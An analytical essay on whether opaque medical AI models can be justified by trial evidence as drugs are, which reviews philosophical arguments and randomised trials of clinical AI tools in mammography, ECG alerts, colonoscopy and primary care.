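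London is right about the source of the error, since a readable model trained on the same records would have given equally bad advice if nobody had noticed the asthma rule. But his main safeguard, a prospective trial, could have found the harm only after some asthmatics had died, and might have missed it altogether. Suppose the intensive care beds that the asthmatics no longer used saved 20 other patients. Total deaths would fall from 104 to 99, and a large enough trial would show an average benefit. Only a separate analysis of asthmatics would show that their deaths had risen from 5 to 20, and researchers would need a reason to do it. Caruana's team had a reason before anyone was sent home, because they had noticed the asthma rule.

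### Whether the more accurate model helps patients more

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show offsetting benefits. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may be a lethal prejudice too. They accept that medicine uses many unexplained treatments, and that this is a strong argument against banning opaque models. But they think this argument leaves open whether doctors should prefer a model they can understand when one is available.

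Hatherley and colleagues mainly argue that a prediction helps patients only if doctors respond to it well. Experts often reject a computer's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake or when they can't see how it reached its answer. In an invented example, doctors would miss a disease in 100 patients. An opaque model flags 95 of them, but doctors act on only 60% of its warnings, so 57 patients get treatment. A readable model flags 90 and doctors act on 80% of its warnings, so 72 get treatment. Hatherley and colleagues don't show that the difference is this large in practice. Doctors may also follow bad advice more readily when it comes from a model they find easy to understand.

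They also doubt that making a model understandable always makes it less accurate. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often do as well as neural networks on the structured data common in medicine. She adds that people who understand a model can find and correct errors in the data, which may make the next version more accurate.

London has a good reply to the argument about doctors' reactions, because a prospective trial would include the effects of those reactions. If the readable model saved more lives, he would have to favour it by his own principle. The remaining dispute is about what to assume before anyone has run the trial. London puts the burden of proof on people who prefer the less accurate model. That seems too strong, since accuracy is a surrogate endpoint. Until someone has compared the two models on patients' outcomes, a small advantage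 in accuracy doesn't create much of a presumption for either model.

### Copying the whole process of drug development

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, treat the comparison with drugs as a guide to method rather than an argument from resemblance. The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid made an argument from resemblance when he said that Mars might have life because it is like the Earth in other ways. A similar argument from drugs to AI models would fail, because the fact that both are opaque doesn't imply that trials, which make drugs reliable, will do the same for models.

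They prefer to call the comparison a *generative analogy*, meaning one that suggests a research strategy. In the 1950s the physicist George Gamow proposed treating the relation between DNA and proteins as a translation from a four-letter code into a 20-letter one. This gave biologists a way to look for the answer, though not the answer itself.

On this account, the strategy to copy is the whole process by which medicine learns to use a molecule. Jonathan Kimmelman and London had described that process in 2015. Before a molecule can be used as a treatment, people need to know the dose, the timing, which patients should take it, what else they can safely take, and what benefit to expect. Kimmelman and London call this information an *intervention ensemble*, and a single successful trial provides only a small part of it.

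Ratti and Zuchowski propose a *learning ensemble* for each AI system, with three kinds of information:

- **Boundaries.** Who can use the system competently, on what equipment, and which patients and machines supplied its data.
- **Performance.** How often it is wrong, overall and in particular groups of patients, how it trades missed cases against false alarms, and how uncertain each output is.
- **Function.** What the system produces, which decision this is meant to serve, and what evidence there is that it can.

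This information helps developers judge whether the system works where they built it, and helps a hospital elsewhere judge whether its patients and equipment are similar enough. Ratti and Zuchowski treat the pneumonia case as a failure of function, because a prediction of death under current treatment can't be used to decide who needs treatment.

They also discuss a 2020 study that claimed to detect cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples with 95 to 100% accuracy. The researchers had classed 7.2% of the DNA fragments as non-human because they didn't match a standard human genome. But tumour DNA contains so many mutations that human fragments can fail to match, and databases of microbes contain a lot of mislabelled human DNA. A reanalysis in 2023 invalidated the findings. Some of the supposed cancer microbes were known only from extreme environments where people don't live. Better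 information about the data could have raised doubts before anyone relied on the accuracy figure.

Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that transparency is redundant, because a learning ensemble can manage the risks of opacity without removing it. This conclusion is too strong. In the cancer study, one warning sign was which microbes the model had picked out, and people could notice it only because they could see which ones it used. In the pneumonia case, a careful developer could have recorded that all the patients had received treatment, but the readable rule drew attention to asthma. Ratti and Zuchowski also count explanation tools among the useful components, because these can show that a model has relied on irrelevant parts of an image. Their examples support the weaker conclusion that people don't need to understand a model completely to use it safely.

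### Whether a model is like a molecule

Doctors can't explain how lithium prevents relapses, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they are careful with patients whose kidneys are failing. Engineers know every step of a model's computation, so in one sense a model is less mysterious than lithium. But they don't know how the computation relates to the disease, so they may not know which patients to worry about.

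Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that drugs and AI models are equally opaque in practice, because a molecule's action in the body involves more interactions than anyone could follow. They may be right that neither can be explained completely, but doctors partly understand how lithium works, and for many models nobody has even that much knowledge.

A larger difference is that a good drug trial implies that some mechanism leads from the drug to the patient's recovery, whereas an accurate prediction doesn't imply that the model has detected the disease. In 2021 researchers found that several systems for spotting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease, which probably reflected how different hospitals positioned their patients. London would say that developers should have tested these systems on X-rays from other hospitals. That would usually reveal the reliance on unrelated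 features, unless the other hospitals followed the same practices.

Drugs also tend to be more stable than AI models. A lithium tablet contains the same ion wherever and whenever it is used. Engineers can leave a model unchanged too, but its accuracy depends on how symptoms, equipment and record-keeping are correlated in a particular place. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a system that learns to diagnose COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell, then gets worse as the virus mutates and its symptoms change. If engineers retrain the system, they have in effect made a new product, and the results of the old trial may no longer apply to it.

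A changing virus can also make a drug ineffective, as omicron did with casirivimab and imdevimab, but the guideline panel knew the mechanism, so it could change its advice without waiting for a new trial. If nobody knows that a model relies on loss of smell, the first warning will be a run of wrong diagnoses. London's continuing audit would catch these errors quickly when a laboratory test gives the right answer within days. For a model that predicts death within five years, the hospital would have to wait five years to check this year's predictions in full.

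Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, call the comparison with drugs misguided for another reason. Medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For instance, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the operator has to control the ways the machines can fail. Cinà and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing, after explanation techniques show them to be clinically implausible. If they are right, explanations can keep hopeless models out of trials, as mechanistic reasoning does with drugs.

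The explanations may also mislead. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes the "interpretability gap" left by heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model. A heat map may show that part of a lung influenced the prediction without showing which feature of it did, and a doctor will tend to assume that the model used whatever feature she sees there. Holm thinks better methods could narrow the gap, for example by adding a description in words.

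### What a doctor owes the patient

Even if an opaque model were as reliable as lithium, a patient might have a stronger claim to an explanation of why the model recommended a treatment than of how lithium works. One answer to London is that a doctor who prescribes lithium still knows her reasons for prescribing it. She knows that the patient has bipolar disorder, that patients of a similar age took part in the trials, and how many of them relapsed. If an opaque model recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts about the patient made a difference to the recommendation.

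This answer has less force when published trials support the treatment, because the doctor can then read the trials and recommend the treatment for her own reasons, using the model only as a source of suggestions. The hard cases are those where a model draws on scattered data to recommend something that nobody has tested for the patient's condition, which are also the cases where it might help most.

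London could reply that the doctor can still give a reason, which is that similar patients in a trial did better when their doctors followed the model. The doctor would say much the same about lithium, but a lithium trial tests one treatment, while a trial of a model that recommends many treatments tests a policy. The policy might do well on average even if some of its rarer recommendations are bad, and the trial would include few patients who received any one of those. London's rule about validated tasks helps here if hospitals define the tasks narrowly.

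Holm grants that testing is sometimes enough to justify relying on a model, but he thinks more is necessary when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In his example, borrowed from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system advises a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is better for her than a smaller operation, and being told that the system is usually right doesn't help her weigh the options. A doctor could partly answer her with the expected survival and side effects of each operation, if trials had measured them. It is less clear whether she also needs to know how the system ranked the operations, since patients rarely learn how a surgeon's intuition works either.

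Fairness raises a stronger objection. Sparrow and Hatherley, in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), accept the parallel with drugs for medical outcomes. They add that medicine also involves relations between people and decisions about who gets scarce resources, and they doubt that an opaque model's output can count as a reason if nobody can follow or evaluate it. Hospitals don't use lithium to decide who gets the last bed in intensive care, but they could use a model's predictions that way. London's safeguards could show that the model predicts survival accurately for every group of patients, but someone would still have to defend giving beds to those most likely to survive. People can defend that rule openly even if the prediction is opaque, but it is harder to answer a patient who suspects that the prediction was wrong in her case.

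Some of these duties don't require understanding how the model works. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that people can address the ethical risks of opacity without solving the technical problem. A hospital could, for example, tell patients when it uses a model and let them ask for a decision without it. *Critical Engagement* (2025) points to a benefit that such measures wouldn't provide. Doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can use it to test and improve their own judgement. This is a good reason to prefer a readable model over an opaque one when they perform about equally, but a weak reason to accept many more missed diagnoses.

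In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. That distinction seems right for now, because a doctor who can check a recommendation against other evidence has her own reasons to offer the patient, while nobody does this checking when a system acts autonomously.

### What each medical position would require

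Howick would treat accuracy as a surrogate, like the suppression of extra heartbeats. He would ask for a well-controlled comparison of patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't. If the first group lived longer or felt better, he wouldn't need to know how the model works. Holman's concern about manipulation suggests that the manufacturer should also fix the version of the model and the main outcome before the trial, because a company that can keep retraining and retesting will eventually get a favourable result by luck.

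The Russo-Williamson thesis covers only causal claims, so it doesn't require a mechanism behind an accurate prediction. The claim that *using* a model saves lives is causal, and Williamson would want evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. The relevant mechanism runs from the model's output through the doctor's decision to the patient. A warning of sepsis, for example, might lead a nurse to give antibiotics an hour earlier. Researchers can establish each of these steps while the model remains opaque. If someone wanted to lower patients' risk by changing a factor that the model relies on, Williamson would ask for evidence that the factor causes the outcome, which the model's accuracy doesn't provide.

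Greenhalgh, Illari and Russo would start with the data, asking what a recorded death means when every patient has had treatment, and who decided which patients counted as having the disease. These questions could have exposed the general flaw in the plan for the pneumonia model without anyone looking inside the model. They would also ask what doctors in the trial did with the model's output, since a trial in which doctors ignored it can't show whether following it would help.

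A hospital could therefore meet all three sets of requirements with an opaque model, but it would need more evidence than accuracy figures. The positions differ more over whether a second hospital may rely on the first one's trial. Howick would probably want new comparative evidence. Williamson would allow the second hospital to argue that the mechanism is similar there, but it would then need to know which features of its patients, scanners and records the model depends on.

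## Randomised trials of clinical AI tools

In 2020 the cardiologist Eric Topol found only seven completed randomised trials of AI tools in real clinical settings, as Genin and Grote (2021) report in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*. By April 2024 he had counted 88. Most measured an intermediate endpoint, such as whether doctors found a polyp, and none had deaths as its main outcome.

### What these trials compare

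In a trial of an AI tool, investigators randomly assign patients, clinicians or whole clinics to a group with the tool or a group without it. The result estimates the average effect of giving these clinicians the tool for these patients, including cases where the clinicians ignored or misread it.

A good trial result therefore doesn't show that the model's reasoning was correct, because even an alert that flagged patients at random might save lives by making busy doctors take a second look. A very accurate alert, meanwhile, might save nobody if the doctors already knew which patients were in danger.

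Randomising patients usually gives large, well-balanced groups, but the same doctor treats some patients with the tool and others without it. If she learns something from the tool, she may treat the comparison patients better too, which would hide part of the tool's benefit. Randomising clinicians mostly avoids this, but few trials have many clinicians. The early trials that Genin and Grote reviewed typically had four to eight.

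When a trial randomises only a few doctors, the tool's effect is hard to separate from the *physician effect*, the difference an individual doctor makes. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors, and three of the six are randomly chosen to get the tool. There is a 1 in 10 chance that all the seniors end up in the same group, and treating more patients wouldn't correct the imbalance. Genin and Grote would rather assign patients to doctors first and then randomise each patient to care with or without the tool, so that every doctor is compared with herself.

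Experience can also change how doctors respond to a tool. Genin and Grote cite a study of dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer with AI support. The less experienced ones benefited a lot, though they often deferred to the AI even when they had been confident in their own diagnosis. Experienced dermatologists benefited only slightly, and when they abandoned a confident diagnosis, they tended to switch to a wrong one. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore overestimate the tool's benefit for a department of specialists.

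In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a different design at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. Doctors who had examined the same patients assessed both versions without knowing which was which. This design can measure how the feedback changed the plans, but not how those changes affected patients' health, because the doctors themselves treated the patients.

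### Mammography in Sweden

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a way to use fewer radiologists per mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains. Earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

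*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Its main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one, because detecting more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily help women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

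The investigators aimed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse than ordinary screening. The trial met this criterion, since the confidence interval ended at 18% worse. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Investigators would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. Even so, ecancer reported that AI cuts diagnoses in the following years by 12%, while AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, claimed in a headline that AI finds more interval cancers.

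Both groups had the same rate of false alarms, with a specificity of 98.5%. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that radiologists caught at screening, was significantly higher with AI. The approximate numbers of cancers in the table were calculated from the published rates.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
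| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups roughly the same number of tumours, so apart from chance, the other 65 or so would have been found later or never. Some women probably benefited from early treatment. Others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them (*overdiagnosis*). Both kinds of detection raise the measured sensitivity. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the women through later screening rounds and count advanced cancers and deaths.

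The result about workload still stands. A screening programme short of radiologists has good evidence that it can use far fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers.

### Electrocardiogram alerts in Taiwan

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large AI trial with deaths as its main outcome. The trial randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. Its model used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict a patient's risk of death. In the alert group, the doctor got a warning if the patient's predicted risk was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. About one in ten hospital patients exceeded this threshold.

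Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group had died, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the true benefit could be close to zero. The reduction was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the warnings were responsible.

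In a secondary result, 0.2% of high-risk patients in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the other group. With roughly 800 high-risk patients in each group, that is about 2 deaths against 19. Few heart treatments prevent nine in ten deaths, so chance has probably exaggerated the difference.

The investigators don't fully know how the alerts saved lives. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Lin explains that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most. Doctors would have given the obviously critical patients intensive care anyway. In the comparison group, a high score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so the model seems to detect serious illness in general.

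Like Russo and Williamson, Genin and Grote want evidence of a mechanism, which in a trial of AI is an "institutional and procedural pathway". To find it, researchers would have to study how the tool changed doctors' decisions, partly by watching the doctors work. Knowing the pathway helps predict whether other hospitals would benefit. If the alerts saved lives by getting patients into intensive care sooner, a hospital with no free intensive care beds can't expect the same benefit.

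A related trial shows why it is risky to infer fewer deaths from better diagnosis. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomised 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital. Their model was designed to detect hearts that pump out an unusually small share of their blood with each beat. Doctors who received its alerts ordered no more heart scans than those who did not, but they diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients, compared with 1.1% without alerts. Among high-risk patients who had a scan, 34% had the condition in the alert group and 20% in the other.

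Deaths within 30 days did not differ (hazard ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). This isn't strong evidence that the alerts are useless, because treatment for a weak heart may take longer than a month to save lives. But the hospital has evidence only that the alerts will help it find more weak hearts, and none that they will reduce deaths.

A third Taiwanese trial, with 43,234 patients, tested ECG alerts for a kind of heart attack that needs urgent treatment to reopen a blocked artery. According to the review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, the alerts reduced the median time between arrival and treatment from 96 to 82 minutes for emergency patients. Treatment time is also a surrogate, but a fairly good one, because heart muscle dies while the artery is blocked.

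The mortality result still needs independent replication. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another systematic review, includes no other randomised trial that reported a reduction in deaths as its main outcome. Lin and colleagues also disclose that many of the investigators could profit from use of the model outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

### Polyps and blinding

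During a colonoscopy, AI software can draw a box around anything in the camera image that looks like a growth in the bowel. Scimex reports that many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas, growths that may become cancerous, when they use such software. Removing adenomas prevents bowel cancer, so detection is a reasonable surrogate endpoint.

However, the benefit of finding more adenomas depends on which ones they are. Genin and Grote discuss two Chinese trials, led by Pu Wang, in which the software mainly helped doctors find small polyps, whose importance for preventing cancer is debatable. Finding a polyp is likely to lead to further procedures, which can harm the patient. As with the extra breast cancers, researchers would need to count later cancers to know how many of these discoveries were useful.

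Wang's team also worried that the doctors' attitudes could distort the results. Doctors working without the software might try harder to beat it. Genin and Grote call this the *John Henry effect*, after the railway worker of American folklore who worked himself to death competing with a steam drill. Doctors with the software might also compete with it, or they might rely on it and look less carefully.

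In their second trial, Wang's team therefore used a sham system that drew boxes around bubbles, faeces and folds in the bowel wall. A senior colleague watched the boxes on a separate monitor and pointed them out with a laser, so the doctor holding the camera couldn't tell which system was in use. Genin and Grote object that the trial compared helpful alerts with "algorithmic sabotage". If the false boxes distracted doctors from real polyps, it exaggerated the software's benefit.

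Genin and Grote suggest having a human expert in another room generate the comparison group's alerts. That would test whether the software is better than a second doctor, so they would add a third group of patients whose doctors get no help. Comparison with this group would show the software's benefit over ordinary care, but the doctors in it would know they were working alone. No design seems to remove every effect of doctors' expectations. This may not matter much to a hospital, since its doctors will also know when the software is on. The hospital does need to know whether the effect lasts once the novelty has worn off, so Genin and Grote recommend trials that run for longer than a few weeks.

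### What happens to doctors' own skill

A longer trial would also give doctors time to become dependent on the tool. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published an observational study of colonoscopies that doctors performed *without* AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5; HMP Global Learning Network). The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible (Rogelberg 2025).

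The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. It was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. For example, if doctors began to reserve the software for patients they thought likely to have polyps, the patients examined without it would have had fewer polyps to find. The investigators adjusted for age and sex, but these capture only part of a patient's risk. They stressed these limits and concluded only that continuous exposure to AI might reduce detection.

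If the effect is real, it complicates the trials as well as medical training. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had the software, and now find them in 33% with it and 22% without it. A trial that compares the same doctors with and without the software would show a gain of 11 percentage points. But detection has risen only 5 points since the hospital bought the software. The other 6 points arise because the doctors have become worse at finding adenomas without it.

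Genin and Grote want long trials in which each doctor serves as her own comparison, but the longer such a trial lasts, the more time the doctors' unaided skill has to decline. Investigators could add a group of doctors who never use the software, though they would need many doctors to keep physician effects small. This wouldn't address Genin and Grote's concern that junior doctors who train with AI may never acquire the skills their seniors had when the trials took place. A trial would have to follow trainees for years to detect this.

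### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have tested language models mainly on written cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through such cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with a language model and 74% without.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the consultation and comment on the diagnosis and treatment. The investigators randomised 103 officers rather than patients, because an officer who saw patients in both groups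 would remember what she had learned from the tool when treating the comparison group.

The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, which means no effect. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which makes the raw percentages misleading if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585.

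Reviewers who rated 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026) reports this result in its title. But the officers in the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they used antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Because the tool comments on notes, it may have improved the notes more than the care.

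Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for OpenAI, had earlier studied the tool at the same clinics. Their *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Agweyu and colleagues report that the version used in that study was almost identical to theirs and reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Fewer recorded errors should eventually mean healthier patients, but the randomised trial was too small to show whether they do. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

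The trial also suggests that the benefit was lost between the tool's advice and the officers' decisions, a problem that a more accurate model wouldn't solve by itself. A panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious kind of warning, and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified in 72% of cases.

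The trial also does not show that the tool is safe in every respect. Reviewers found no serious harm attributable to it among 4,693 patients, but by the rule of three, the risk of such harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600. The investigators note that a trial able to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths might need more than 100,000 patients.

### New versions and new hospitals

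The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better, so they present their results as a benchmark for that moment rather than a lasting estimate. They may be right, but a trial of the old version can't confirm it. An update could also improve the advice but make the tool less useful, for example by making its comments too long to read during a consultation.

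A developer could keep the tested version and accept that it will become outdated, or test each new version on stored cases, which takes much less time than a trial but measures only accuracy. As a compromise, the developer could specify in advance which changes it may make and what tests each must pass, and have a regulator approve the plan. This should work well for a small change, such as retraining an ECG model for a new machine, but badly for replacing one language model with another, because nobody can list beforehand all the ways their advice might differ. Genin and Grote see a further danger in systems that keep learning while in use, because a system that treated all groups of patients fairly when tested could later become biased.

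Moving a tool to another clinic can cause problems even if the model stays the same. When Google Health introduced a system for detecting diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand, poor lighting spoiled many photographs of patients' eyes. The system rejected more than a fifth of all the photographs, and the patients affected had to come back another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

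Genin and Grote point out that such problems could bias a trial. If the investigators counted only patients whose photographs the system had accepted, the AI group would contain too many people from well-equipped clinics, who are probably richer. Comparing all patients in the groups to which they were randomised, whether or not the system worked for them, avoids this bias. But the result would still apply only to clinics with similar lighting and connections. The transport formula can adjust for differences between patients if the investigators recorded them, but a trial at one or two hospitals provides little evidence about how the result depends on the hospital.

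Better reporting helps with some of this. Under CONSORT-AI, an extension of the standard guidelines for reporting trials, investigators should describe the model, the clinical setting, how clinicians interacted with the tool, and cases where it failed or misled them. Ratti and Zuchowski based their learning ensemble partly on these guidelines. But CONSORT-AI doesn't cover trial design, so a study could follow it fully and still compare good alerts with distracting ones.

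A randomised trial also doesn't make the tested model available to other hospitals. Lin and colleagues published the code for training their ECG model but not the trained model, which is proprietary. A hospital that uses the code to train a version on its own patients will have a different model from the one tested in the trial.

Agweyu and colleagues report the model's release and settings. They give the release as May 2025, but they began enrolling patients on 22 April. Either the model changed during the trial or the label is imprecise, and a hospital trying to reproduce the result would need to know which.

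### What a hospital may conclude

Each trial supports using a particular version of a tool, in a particular workflow, for the outcome it measured. A screening programme like Sweden's has good reason to adopt the MASAI procedure to save radiologists' time. The trial provides no evidence that software can read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

The Taiwanese hospitals that tested the mortality alert have reason to keep using it. A hospital elsewhere has reason to test it, preferably by introducing it for randomly chosen patients first, which would cost little more than switching it on for everyone. The Kenyan clinics can reasonably keep AI Consult for better notes, at about four US cents per patient, but shouldn't tell patients that it will make them healthier.

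None of these trials tested what happens when a hospital uses several tools at once. Doctors who respond to rare alerts from one tool may stop reading alerts when ten systems send them all day, and each tool could then fail even though it worked in its own trial.
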